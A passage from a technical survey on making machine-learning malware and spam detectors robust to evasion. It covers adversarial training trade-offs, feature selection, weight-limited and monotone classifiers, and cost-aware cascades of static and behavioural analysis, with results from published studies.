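Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. On photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The network trained without dropout had evidently lost more accuracy than its robustness required. Ordinary training with dropout still reached a higher standard accuracy, 96.7%.

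The assumption of separation is doubtful for malware. Yang and colleagues measured separation only in images, and feature extraction can give a malicious and a benign program the same values. When Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted whole programs with their own packer, the static features retained almost nothing that distinguished malicious programs from benign ones. An attacker who can add thousands of fragments of benign code is also not limited to small changes.

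### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still do not agree on why robust training lowers accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

One possible reason for the conflict is that the network is too small. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied how networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. An attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once, and the effects add up to a large false signal. In small artificial networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. If robustness requires less overlap, a network of a given size can store fewer features, which would explain the lower accuracy. Gorton and Lewis could measure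 overlap only indirectly in a full-sized image network and could not vary it there, so the evidence that overlap causes vulnerability to attacks comes from the artificial networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied how many inputs a network accepts as members of a class. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of that class. Most of these images look like noise to a person. Because they vary in nearly every possible direction, almost any photograph is close to an image that the network assigns to the wrong class. Across 18 networks, those whose accepted images varied in fewer directions were more robust, but even the most robust networks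 accepted far more images than a person would.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, give a more optimistic result for classifiers that can take any shape. They compare the class boundary of the most accurate classifier with that of the classifier that performs best against changes of size ε. The second boundary lies within a constant times ε of the first if the first is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. They describe the bound of Tsipras and colleagues as a bound for linear classifiers, although its proof covers all classifiers.

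The new theorem does not remove the conflict in the artificial problem. It requires continuous features, but the strong feature in that problem takes only two values. It also limits how far the boundary moves rather than how many inputs end up on the wrong side. In the artificial problem, the average of the weak features is typically only 0.03 from zero, so even a small move of the boundary could affect most inputs.

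The theorem's guarantee for finite data also requires an enormous sample. The number of examples needed grows like (1/ε) raised to the power *Cd*, where *d* is the number of features and *C* is between 1.5 and 3. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples, up to a constant factor. Malware detectors often use thousands of features.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), however, proves that for some data drawn from overlapping bell curves, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount, no matter how much data is available.

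A feature can be robust to attack and still be a bad choice. In the artificial problem, adversarial training puts all the weight on the strong feature. If that feature were spurious, like the address of Google's store in the Android experiment, the classifier would fail on apps from elsewhere. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies this conflict between resisting attacks and working on new data. It finds that the conflict does not always arise and depends on how well the features separate the classes.

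### Losing features altogether

So far, the attacker has changed many features slightly. A detector can also lose a few features completely, for example when a program is packed or a sandbox run fails.

A hypothetical detector has five indicators, each either present or absent. It adds up the weights of those present and flags any program that scores at least 4.5. A malicious program shows all five. The table compares two sets of weights, both of which give that program a score of 8.

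| Indicators lost | Weights 4, 1, 1, 1, 1: lowest score | Weights 1.6 each: lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| One | 4 (missed) | 6.4 |
| Two | 3 (missed) | 4.8 |
| Three | 2 (missed) | 3.2 (missed) |

With equal weights, the detector still flags the program after losing any two indicators, whereas it misses the program after losing just the first if the weights are uneven.

Equal weights can reduce accuracy on benign programs. Suppose 0.1% of benign programs show the first indicator and 10% show each of the others, all independently. The uneven detector flags a program only if it shows the first indicator and at least one other, as 0.034% of benign programs do. The equal-weight detector flags any program with at least three indicators, as 0.37% do. It raises about eleven times as many false alarms because it gives the most reliable indicator no more weight than the rest.

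Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, developed a way to learn weights that tolerate such losses. An ordinary linear classifier with weights *w* has a margin *y*(*w* · *x*) on each example, which is positive when it is right. Suppose an adversary can delete any *K* features by setting them to zero. The most damaging choice is to delete the *K* features with the largest contributions *ywⱼxⱼ*. If those contributions add up to *s*, the training loss for that example is

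max(0, 1 − *y*(*w* · *x*) + *s*).

Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on large weights. A classifier that depends heavily on a few features has a large *s*, so training pushes it to spread its weight across more features. The adversary can delete different features from each example, so the method suits a detector whose inputs lack different features for different reasons.

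The researchers compared their method with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. They trained both to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 50 complete images of each digit. They then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images, and the error rate rose more slowly with their method. On a public collection of spam and ordinary email, where the features recorded 57 terms, their method made fewer errors even when no features were missing, so robustness and accuracy improved together in that case. They suggest that the support vector machine had overfitted the 50 training emails, or that the nature of the emails had changed.

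These results came from favourable conditions, because the researchers chose *K* using separate examples with the same number of features deleted as in the test. A developer may not know how many features will be missing. The best *K* was also smaller than the number of features deleted, because random deletions do less harm than the worst case. For one pair of digits with 50 pixels deleted, the best *K* was 25.

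The method also requires a lot of computation in its original form. With *n* examples and *d* features, the number of values to solve for grows with *n* × *d*, compared with *n* + *d* for a support vector machine. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about a thousand examples and a thousand features. For EMBER2024, *n* × *d* is about 8 billion.

Spreading weight across features protects a classifier against losing a few of them, but can leave it vulnerable to an attacker who shifts them all. In the artificial problem with 10,000 weak features, a classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the shift but does no better than chance if that feature is missing. The average of the weak features fails under the shift, but is still right 98.3% of the time when a random half of them are missing. This tolerance depends on the losses being random, because an attacker who could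 choose which features to delete from each input would need to remove only about 113 of the 10,000 to bring a typical average down to zero.

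## Choosing and constraining features for robustness

A developer who expects attackers to alter features can leave out those that are easy to alter, or keep them and limit their influence on the score. Most of the methods for doing this date from before 2021, and a comparison from November 2026 shows how well some of them still work.

### Scoring features by the effort of evasion

Developers often reduce the number of features to save computation. Ordinary feature selection looks for the set that gives the highest accuracy on unaltered data. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, cite several studies in which such selection made evasion easier, because an attacker had to alter fewer features. One likely reason is that selection drops features that repeat information in others. These redundant features add little accuracy, but an attacker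 would have had to alter them too.

Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the set θ of *m* features that maximises

*G*(θ) + λ*S*(θ).

*G* is accuracy on unaltered data. *S* is the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious input past the classifier, averaged over malicious inputs and divided by the largest such average among the candidate sets. λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for security. Suppose one of two candidate sets has 98% accuracy and takes an average of three changes to evade, while the other has 97% accuracy and takes six. With λ = 0.5, the first set scores 0.98 + 0.25 = 1.23 and the second scores 0.97 + 0.5 = 1.47, so the method picks the second, which is harder to evade.

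The search is slow because it adds or removes one feature at a time, and for every candidate set it trains classifiers and simulates attacks on them. Building up a set of 100 features from a list of 500 means testing 45,050 candidate sets.

In a spam test, the features recorded which of 500 words an email contained. Without an attack, the new filters did about as well as those built by ordinary feature selection. When the attacker could alter up to 20 words per email, the new filters caught significantly more spam at a false positive rate of 1%, whether they used 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. But they only delayed the attacker, who could still get almost any spam through by altering 20 words. This was true even of an attacker who knew only which words the filter used and had trained a substitute filter on 500 emails.

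Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on malicious PDF files, using the counts of 114 keywords as features. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any. The method mostly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files, because an attacker who can only add keywords cannot imitate a benign file's low counts. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall significantly. But with only 500 training files, the results varied so much that few of the gains against a fully informed attacker were statistically significant.

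### When fewer features help and when they hurt

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, who knew the work of Zhang and colleagues from an earlier version, reached the opposite conclusion about ordinary selection. They used Lasso, which selects features during training by minimising

training loss + λ Σ |*wⱼ*|.

The penalty pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and a larger λ removes more features. The table compares the reduced classifiers with ones that used every feature.

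| Data | Features kept | Loss of accuracy | Security score, relative to all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s and 9s | 100 of 784 | 1.5% | 2 times |
| Handwritten 7s and 9s | 10 of 784 | 4.5% | 5 times |
| Ransomware, counts of system calls | 10 of 232 | 6% | 3.5 times |
| Malicious PDF files, keywords | 10 of 114 | 0.3% | 1.7 times |

The apparent benefit in the PDF result depends on how Bao and colleagues calculate the score. They find the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, measure it in three ways, and adjust two of the measures for the number of features. One adjusted measure is the total change divided by the number of features. If that average rose by 70% on the PDF data, the total change needed to fool the 10-feature classifier would still be about 85% smaller than for the 114-feature one. On the digits, fooling the full classifier took about three times as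 much total change as fooling the 10-pixel one.

Bao and colleagues argue that the average matters more, because altered inputs then differ more from genuine ones and a separate statistical check could catch them. That is reasonable if the operator runs such a check, but a spammer who has to alter five words instead of fifteen still has less work to do.

The two studies also assume different attackers. A detector that spreads its weight over many features can still work after losing a few, but a small shift in every feature can defeat it.

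Suppose two linear detectors, with features scaled from 0 to 1, both score a malicious program 2 points above the threshold. One has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the other has four features, each with a weight of 1. An attacker who can move a feature across its full range must change 20 features to bring the 100-feature detector's score down to the threshold, but only two for the four-feature detector. If the attacker instead shifts every feature by 0.3, the 100-feature detector's score falls by 3 points and the program evades it. The four-feature detector's score falls by only 1.2 points, so it still detects the program.

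Using fewer features therefore tends to make a detector more robust to small changes across all features, but less robust to large changes in a few. Adding a permission or a keyword is usually a large change to a few features. Feature selection can help against both kinds of change by removing features that are pure noise. A classifier trained on little data gives such features some weight by accident, and an attacker can exploit that weight.

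### Limiting each feature's weight

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, kept thousands of features and limited the weight of each. Their method, Sec-SVM, trains a support vector machine in the usual way, except that every weight must satisfy

*w*min ≤ *wₖ* ≤ *w*max.

Changing *K* yes-or-no features can then lower the score by at most *K* times the largest absolute weight. To reach the same accuracy, training has to spread weight over more features. The researchers chose the weight limits by simulating attacks on validation data. They kept the bonus for security small so that detection of unaltered malware would not suffer much.

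Demontis and colleagues trained Sec-SVM on 30,000 apps from the DREBIN collection, using 10,000 features. Its largest weight was about 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary support vector machine (SVM). At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only slightly less unaltered malware than the ordinary SVM. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could cut the ordinary SVM's true positive rate to 60% by changing two features per app, but needed 15 changes to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this about a tenfold improvement, although 15 is only 7.5 times two.

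They also tried using only features from the manifest, which attackers in their experiments could not remove. This version did significantly worse on unaltered apps, so restricting a detector to features that are hard to remove can reduce its accuracy.

Spreading weight evenly across features does not guarantee security. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear spam filters and found almost no correlation between how evenly a filter's weights were spread and how many changes an attacker needed to evade it. They suggest that evenness is a poor measure because it ignores the data, such as which words spam usually contains. Sec-SVM may have avoided this problem because its developers used simulated attacks to choose the weight limits.

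Fifteen changes are also not many for an attacker who can add whole blocks of code. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) retested Sec-SVM on Android apps from 2022 to 2024. An attacker who knew the model and could add up to 100 fragments of benign code got all the malware it had detected past it. Without an attack, Sec-SVM's F1 score was 0.269, compared with 0.305 for the ordinary DREBIN detector.

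### Giving each change its own cost

Sec-SVM's experiments count every change equally, though some changes are far harder for attackers to make than others. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) accounted for these differences when training decision trees.

A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of tests such as "is this feature below 0.4?" Ordinary training tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes. Chen and colleagues specify how far an attacker can move each feature, from its value *x* to anything between *x* − *l* and *x* + *h*, where *l* and *h* are small if the change is hard to make. For each possible threshold, training finds the examples an attacker could move across it and places each on whichever side makes the separation worse. It then keeps the threshold that best separates the classes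 after this simulated attack. In their six-example illustration, the ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly without an attack but only four under attack, while the robust one classifies five correctly in both cases.

They tested the method on links in Twitter spam, using 25 features. For each feature, they judged whether raising it would have a negligible, low, medium or high cost for a spammer, and did the same for lowering it. Using fewer hashtags has a negligible cost, for example, but spreading a malicious page over more addresses means paying for more servers that tolerate criminal use. The table shows some of the results. The last column comes from an attack that finds the lowest-cost way to evade each detector, given these cost classes.

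| Training | Change allowed for negligible, low, medium and high costs | Accuracy | FPR | Cost of evasion, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 99.38% | 0.89% | 1 |
| Earlier robust method | 3% for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 8.0 |
| Earlier robust method | 5% for every feature | 94.51% | 7.27% | 13.3 |
| Earlier robust method | 10% for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 15.6 |
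| Cost-aware | 8%, 4%, 2%, 0% | 98.24% | 2.05% | 9.9 |
| Cost-aware | 12%, 6%, 3%, 0% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 10.6 |
| Cost-aware | 32%, 16%, 8%, 0% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 3.4 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the 10.6-fold increase, but the milder setting above it is probably the better choice because it gives nearly as much protection with half the false positive rate. Training the detector to allow for much larger changes made it worse in every respect, so a developer has to test several settings. At its two stronger settings, the earlier method made evasion even more expensive but flagged about 7% and 12% of harmless links.

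The measured benefit depends on accurate cost estimates, because the attack and the training used the same cost classes. If a change assumed to be expensive became cheap, the detector would have no protection against it. The researchers altered only the features and did not build working spam campaigns.

Newer evidence suggests that training against limited changes does not stop an attacker who can make many additions. Herzog and colleagues tested a 2023 forest of decision trees designed to resist changes up to a set size, and the attack that defeated Sec-SVM also got all of the detected malware past this forest. They did not test the cost-aware trees.

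### Models that additions cannot weaken

If attackers can add items with almost no effort, a developer can design a monotone model, meaning one whose score never falls when something is added. A linear detector with yes-or-no features is monotone if none of its weights is negative. The attacks on DREBIN described earlier worked by adding items with negative weights, which a monotone version would not have.

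Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied monotonic classification to Windows programs. Using more than a million files from VirusTotal, they detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1% in a test that followed time order. This was about 13% lower than the detection rate of an unrestricted classifier, because a monotone model cannot count any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. Microsoft, which credits them with proposing the method, notes that attackers routinely add clean features to malware, and that evading a monotone model requires removing malicious ones.

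The same idea works for program behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes neural networks that read a program's execution log. Each new line can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malware, so harmless extra calls, like those Digregorio and colleagues added to malware, should not lower it. The detector can also flag a program before it finishes running, because nothing the program does later can reverse the decision.

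Herzog and colleagues aim to reduce the loss of accuracy. They cite a 2025 proof by Gimenez and colleagues that any detector fully robust to additions is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to some internal representation of the program. A developer who wants full robustness therefore cannot avoid monotonicity, but can choose a better representation.

Their detector, MalSets, treats an Android app as a set *S* of text strings, such as permissions and function names. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small neural network φ turns that list into 200 new numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest value from any string in the app:

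*rⱼ*(*S*) = max φⱼ(*s*), over all strings *s* in *S*.

The score is *f*(*S*) = *b* + Σ *wⱼrⱼ*(*S*), where no *wⱼ* is negative. Suppose there are only two positions, and an app has strings with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). The maxima are 0.9 and 0.6, and adding a string with values (0.1, 0.3) changes neither. If the detector used averages instead, adding that string would lower the first average from 0.55 to 0.4.

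Only the last two steps have to be monotone, so φ can be an ordinary neural network. The encoder also accepts strings that did not exist when training ended, which matters because 85% of the distinct strings in the later apps did not occur in the training year.

Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on Google Play apps from 2021, updated it with 400 newly labelled apps a month, and tested it over 30 months from July 2022. About 10% of the apps were malicious. The middle column of results shows the share of initially detected malware that evaded each detector in the strongest attack. For the last column, the attacker altered all malware from January 2022 onwards, and the researchers retrained the detectors on some of the altered apps.

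| Detector | F1 without attack | Detected malware that evaded | F1 with all malware altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.305 | 100% | 0.000 |
| DREBIN, monotone | 0.236 | 0% | 0.236 |
| LightGBM decision trees | 0.381 | 100% | 0.091 |
| Monotone trees, as in Incer and colleagues | 0.239 | 0% | 0.239 |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 0.436 | 100% | 0.323 |
| MalSets without the monotone last step | 0.481 | 96.5% | 0.367 |
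| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% | 0.384 |

MalSets clearly outperforms the earlier monotone models on this data. Its advantage comes mainly from its better representation, because it still loses 20% of its F1 score under the monotone constraint, nearly as much as DREBIN's 23%. Constraining every layer of an ordinary neural network reduces F1 far more, from 0.375 to 0.131.

Whether the constraint is worthwhile depends on how much malware attackers alter. The unrestricted version of MalSets scores 0.097 higher on F1 than the constrained version when no malware is altered, and 0.017 lower when all of it is. The second gap is small because retraining on altered apps helps the unrestricted version recover. If its F1 fell in proportion to the share of altered malware, it would remain the better choice until that share reached about 85%. In a harsher test, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector's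 confidence was high enough that the app was not sent to an analyst for labelling. The unrestricted version's F1 was then 0.303, and the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 55%.

The monotone constraint costs accuracy partly because some malware has only features that a benign app also has. A monotone detector must score that benign app at least as high as the malware. This problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used only 10,000 strings, but 3% when it used all of them. In this setting, the detector performed better without feature selection.

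MalSets relies on an OpenAI text encoder, which could change or disappear. Three older encoders did about as well in the unrestricted version, so a developer could use one that runs locally.

### What attackers can still remove

A monotone model's guarantee covers only added features. An attacker who encrypts part of an app may remove the strings that made it look malicious, and Herzog and colleagues exclude both removal and obfuscation from their tests. The guarantee also does not cover poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, for example by adding malicious-looking features to harmless apps that later enter the training set.

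Monotone scoring does not suit some features. Adding content to a Windows file can lower its average entropy or the share of its bytes with a particular value, so a model that uses such features needs another defense as well.

Randomised smoothing covers removals as well as additions, but only up to a limit. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply it to 2,381 static features of Windows programs, arranged in groups of about 50. They make 50 copies of a program's features, set a random fifth of the groups to zero in each copy, add noise to some of the rest, and take a majority vote of the classifier's verdicts on the copies. A larger majority lets them certify the verdict against a larger change. However, the limit is on changes to the features, and a small change to a program can alter many of them.

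Another option is to identify conserved features. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a conserved feature as one that an attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malicious function. For instance, a PDF that attacks its reader through JavaScript may stop working if the attacker removes the JavaScript tag.

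They studied four PDF detectors. Two used the file's structure, meaning the paths that connect its objects, and two used its content and metadata, such as keyword counts and the author's name. They hardened each detector through repeated rounds of adversarial training with feature-space attacks, then tested it against EvadeML. This attack inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real files and uses a sandbox to check that the files are still malicious.

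The hardening worked for the content-based detectors but not for the structure-based ones. The simulated attacks had been free to remove features that real malware needs, so the structure-based detectors had trained against many files that could not exist. When Tong and colleagues required the simulated attacks to leave these "conserved" features unchanged, hardening worked for the structure-based detectors too. Ordinary statistical methods could not identify the conserved features, so the researchers developed a separate algorithm to find them. The statistical methods presumably failed because a feature can predict malware well without being necessary to it.

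Hardening detectors with EvadeML protected them well against EvadeML but little against other attacks on real files. Detectors hardened in feature space, with conserved features fixed, resisted all the attacks tested, including those that changed the conserved features. Their robustness therefore did not depend on those features alone.

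## Using cheap and expensive features in sequence

A detector can measure different features for different files. Static features take a fraction of a second to extract and are enough to classify many files, so a system can save slow behavioural analysis for the rest. Microsoft's system handled Bad Rabbit this way, and Trident similarly saves Gemini for hard cases.

### How a cascade works

A cascade is a sequence of detectors in which each stage passes only the files it can't classify to the next stage, which uses more resources. For Windows malware, the first stage usually compares a file with signatures of known malware and hashes of known harmless programs. If nothing matches, a static model estimates the probability that the file is malicious. If that estimate is uncertain, the last stage runs the program and classifies its behaviour.

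For a small number δ, the static stage passes a file as benign if *p* ≤ δ, flags it if *p* ≥ 1 − δ, and forwards it as uncertain otherwise. With δ = 0.01, it passes a file with *p* = 0.005, flags one with *p* = 0.995, and forwards one with *p* = 0.6.

If static analysis takes *s* seconds, behavioural analysis takes *b* seconds, and the system forwards a share *q* of all files, the expected time per file is

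*s* + *q* × *b*.

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade called OBELISK, with *s* about 0.26 seconds and *b* about 8.1 seconds. Forwarding 10% of files would take an average of about 1.1 seconds per file, and forwarding 50% about 4.3 seconds. Matching signatures adds only hundredths of a second. OBELISK runs programs in a fast emulator, but with a sandbox that took four minutes per file, forwarding 10% would take an average of about 24 seconds per file.

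Most of the time saved comes from the lower threshold. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier cascade that had no lower threshold, so every file that the static stage did not flag went to the emulator. The cascade took an average of 0.2 seconds for malware and 6.3 seconds for benign files. Since nearly all files on real computers are benign, the average in practice would be close to 6.3 seconds.

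The share of forwarded files can also jump after deployment. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a static filter that sends suspicious files to a sandbox. The filter forwarded 0.09% of benign files built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% of those built with unfamiliar ones. If one new file in 1,000 is malicious, the sandbox receives about 0.2% of new files when the tools are familiar and about 30% when they are not. With OBELISK's timings, the average processing time per file would rise from 0.28 to 2.7 seconds. An operator with only enough sandboxes for the usual load would then have a long queue.

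### Accuracy and computing time in OBELISK

OBELISK's first stage uses 236 signatures and the hashes of 2,648 Windows system files. The researchers discarded any signature that matched a benign training file. The static stage is a decision-tree model that uses EMBER features, and the last stage is Nebula, a neural network that processes the emulator's reports as text.

A cascade can save time in both training and use, because later stages can skip files that earlier stages have already classified. Ponte and colleagues compared four versions.

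| Version | Static model's training data | Behavioural model's training data | Can the static stage pass files as benign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 usable reports | No |
| OBV1 | All 100,212 files | All 67,611 usable reports | Yes |
| OBV2 | 79,319 files that the first stage did not recognise | All 67,611 usable reports | Yes |
| OBV3 | 79,319 files that the first stage did not recognise | 3,373 to 59,461 reports on files that the static model found uncertain | Yes |

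They tested each OBV version with 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037. They compared these configurations and the standard version, 37 in total, at a false positive rate of about 1%.

OBV3 with the largest δ was the fastest to train and still had a TPR of about 96%. The standard version, OBV1 and OBV2 all took more than 100 hours, mostly spent running the training files in the emulator. At 8.1 seconds each, 67,611 files take about 152 hours, while 3,373 take less than 8 hours.

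The standard version took more than 4 seconds to classify a file, about ten times as long as most of the others. Its behavioural stage correctly classified about 47% of the test files, most of them benign. Putting 47% into the formula gives 4.1 seconds, which agrees with the measurement. When the static stage could label files as benign, it classified about 80% of the test files by itself.

The OBV versions' TPR fell as δ got smaller, because they forwarded more files to the behavioural model and used its verdicts, which are less accurate than the static model's. A developer therefore can't assume that the most resource-intensive stage should determine the final verdict.

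### What attackers gain from a shortcut

The researchers then altered malware by adding content from benign programs or appending bytes to the end of the file. They started from 700 malicious files and assumed four levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker knew nothing about the system, knew its signatures, had a copy of its static model, or had both the signatures and the model. An attack on a file counted as successful if any of the alterations available at that level got the file past the whole system.

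The standard version was the most robust at almost every level, and tied with the best of the others when the attacker had only the static model. In the standard version, an attacker who evades the static model must still evade the behavioural one. In OBV3 with δ = 0.037, however, a file passes once its static score drops to 3.7%, so evading the static model is enough. The behavioural model in that configuration, trained on only 3,373 reports, stopped almost none of the altered files that reached it.

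OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust at δ values of about 0.003 and 0.005, not at the smallest δ. The most robust form of OBV3 also used 0.003, and its TPR under attack averaged less than 10% below that of the standard version. Ponte and colleagues recommend this form when no single requirement dominates, and the standard version only when security matters most and users can wait several seconds.

Signatures were surprisingly effective in the standard version. They stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker did not know the signatures, because content added to the malware sometimes matched one. They stopped about 25% when the attacker knew the signatures and avoided such content. Some antivirus programs store their signatures on the user's computer, where an attacker can read them.

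Even failed attacks slowed the system, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload the emulator on purpose.

The researchers did not attack the behavioural stage, because they found no stable public tools for doing so. Such attacks are possible, as Digregorio and colleagues showed with call sequences, and might reduce the standard version's lead. The researchers also prepared their attacks against the early stages or a substitute for them, then tried the results on the whole system. An attacker who could test each change on the whole system would do at least as well.

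The accuracy figures are probably optimistic too. The researchers set the final thresholds using the test files, and they left out files that the software could not analyse. The emulator had produced reports for only 78,084 of the 100,212 training files, so a working system would often encounter such files.

### Static and behavioural features compared again

*A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations in Machine Learning*, by Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues at UCLouvain, compares ordinary lists of features with graphs, such as call graphs. It measures collection time, accuracy and robustness on one set of 32-bit Windows programs. The training malware came from the BODMAS collection and the benign programs from Chocolatey. A second test used malware and free software from other sources.

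| | Static list | Static graph | Behavioural list | Behavioural graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful extraction, BODMAS malware | 100% | 91.3% | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| Successful extraction, Chocolatey programs | 99.8% | 99.2% | 81.9% | 83.0% |
| Median extraction time, excluding the sandbox | 0.027 s | 0.224 s | 0.031 s | 0.141 s |
| F1, same sources as training | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
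| F1, other sources | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.584 | 0.467 |
| F1, files packed with UPX | 0.958 | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.809 |

The sandbox adds three to five minutes per file, so behavioural features take thousands of times as long to collect as the static list. They did not make detection more accurate. On files from other sources, the detector caught 53.7% of the malware with the static list and 41.4% with the behavioural list.

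This seems to contradict Dambra and colleagues, who found that behavioural features did better on unfamiliar malware families. But they trained on 670 families, while Bettaieb and colleagues started with 20, which may have been too few to show which behaviours malware has in common. Bettaieb and colleagues also used a sandbox with no simulated network, so malware that needed a control server would have done little.

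The static graph model caught all the packed malware, but only because it flagged nearly every packed file, including about 94% of the benign ones. UPX could pack only about a quarter of the test files, so these results cover only the files it could pack.

An attack that altered the files but not their behaviour got 99.1% of the detected malware past the static list model. None of these files got past the graph model. This is weak evidence that the graph model is robust, because the attack was designed for the static list model. The researchers did not attack the behavioural models.

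Retraining the static list model on altered malware raised its accuracy on altered files from the same sources to 99.9%. But its accuracy was only 10.6% on altered files from other sources, and fell from 76.4% to 53.2% on unaltered files from those other sources.

A behavioural model that is worse on its own could still help a cascade if it caught malware that the static stage missed. In SLIFER, adding an emulator gave little or no improvement in detection and increased false positives. On one of the two test collections, the TPR stayed at 94% while the FPR rose from 2.5% to 4.1%. On the other, the TPR rose from 88% to 89% and the FPR from 5.8% to 6.4%. The emulator often failed, however, so a full sandbox might do better.

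### Paying for features one at a time

A cascade collects features in a fixed order, which is harder to choose when there are more features to consider. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), for example, adds analysis of a computer's memory, which can reveal unpacked code but takes extra resources and time. The best feature to collect next may depend on what the detector has already found. CATO, described earlier, chooses one set of features for all connections, but other methods choose separately for each input.

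Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2017), in *Classification with Costly Features using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat classification as a series of purchases. At each step, a neural network either buys another feature or gives its verdict. It learns to minimise the average of

error + λ × total cost of the features bought,

where the error is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. Suppose a detector has a 20% chance of being wrong about a file, and a sandbox report would reduce this to 8%. If the report costs 10 units and λ = 0.01, the detector pays 0.10 to reduce its expected error by 0.12, so the report is worth buying. At a cost of 15 units, it isn't.

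For each feature, the network's input contains the value, or 0 if the feature has not been collected, and a marker for whether it has been collected. Without the marker, a measured value of 0 would look the same as a missing one.

The network can also collect all the remaining features and pass the input to a separate, stronger classifier. On a physics dataset with 50 features, the network classified 40% of inputs using fewer than 15 features, almost always without the other classifier. But in another test, the other classifier had nearly memorised the training data, so the network learned to rely on it too much and did worse than a version without it.

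Birman, Hindi and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to malware. Their system, SPIREL, gets verdicts from whole detectors, which take between 0.7 and 44 seconds on average. One version cut the running time by about 80% and lowered accuracy and F1 by only 0.5%. The researchers had found that using true running times discouraged the system from choosing slow but accurate detectors, so they replaced times over one second with 1 + log₂(time), up to a limit. Without the limit, 44 seconds would count as about 6.5. An operator whose sandboxes are already full might prefer to use the true time.

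The same idea can work while a program is running. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that watches event counts from the processor and turns on detailed tracing only when the risk rises. Using the counts alone lowered accuracy by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Tracing all the time gave high accuracy but used much more memory.

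A simpler rule needs no reinforcement learning. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, studies a method that gives each feature *j* the score

expected information gain of *j* − λ × cost of *j*.

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label, measured in bits. The method collects the feature with the highest score and stops when no score is positive or the budget runs out.

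For a detector with two possible verdicts, this rule produces a cascade's two thresholds. If a behavioural report takes 8.1 seconds and λ is 0.05 bits per second, the report has to provide at least 0.405 bits. A file with a 50% chance of being malicious has 1 bit of uncertainty, so a good report is worth collecting. At 2%, the uncertainty is only 0.14 bits, so even a perfect report would provide too little information. The detector will therefore forward a file only if its probability of being malicious is between about 8% and 92%.

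A weakness of this rule is that information gain measures uncertainty rather than harm, so the rule treats a 2% chance of malware the same as a 98% chance. An operator might want a sandbox run to rule out even a 2% chance of ransomware.

On 4,000 small artificial problems that Bingham could solve exactly, the rule was close to optimal. In a test on 202,971 hospital admissions, the tests it selected cost 6.6% as much as ordering every test, but its average F1 across 21 conditions was only 0.180. Bingham also found that some competing methods acquired no features once features had a cost.

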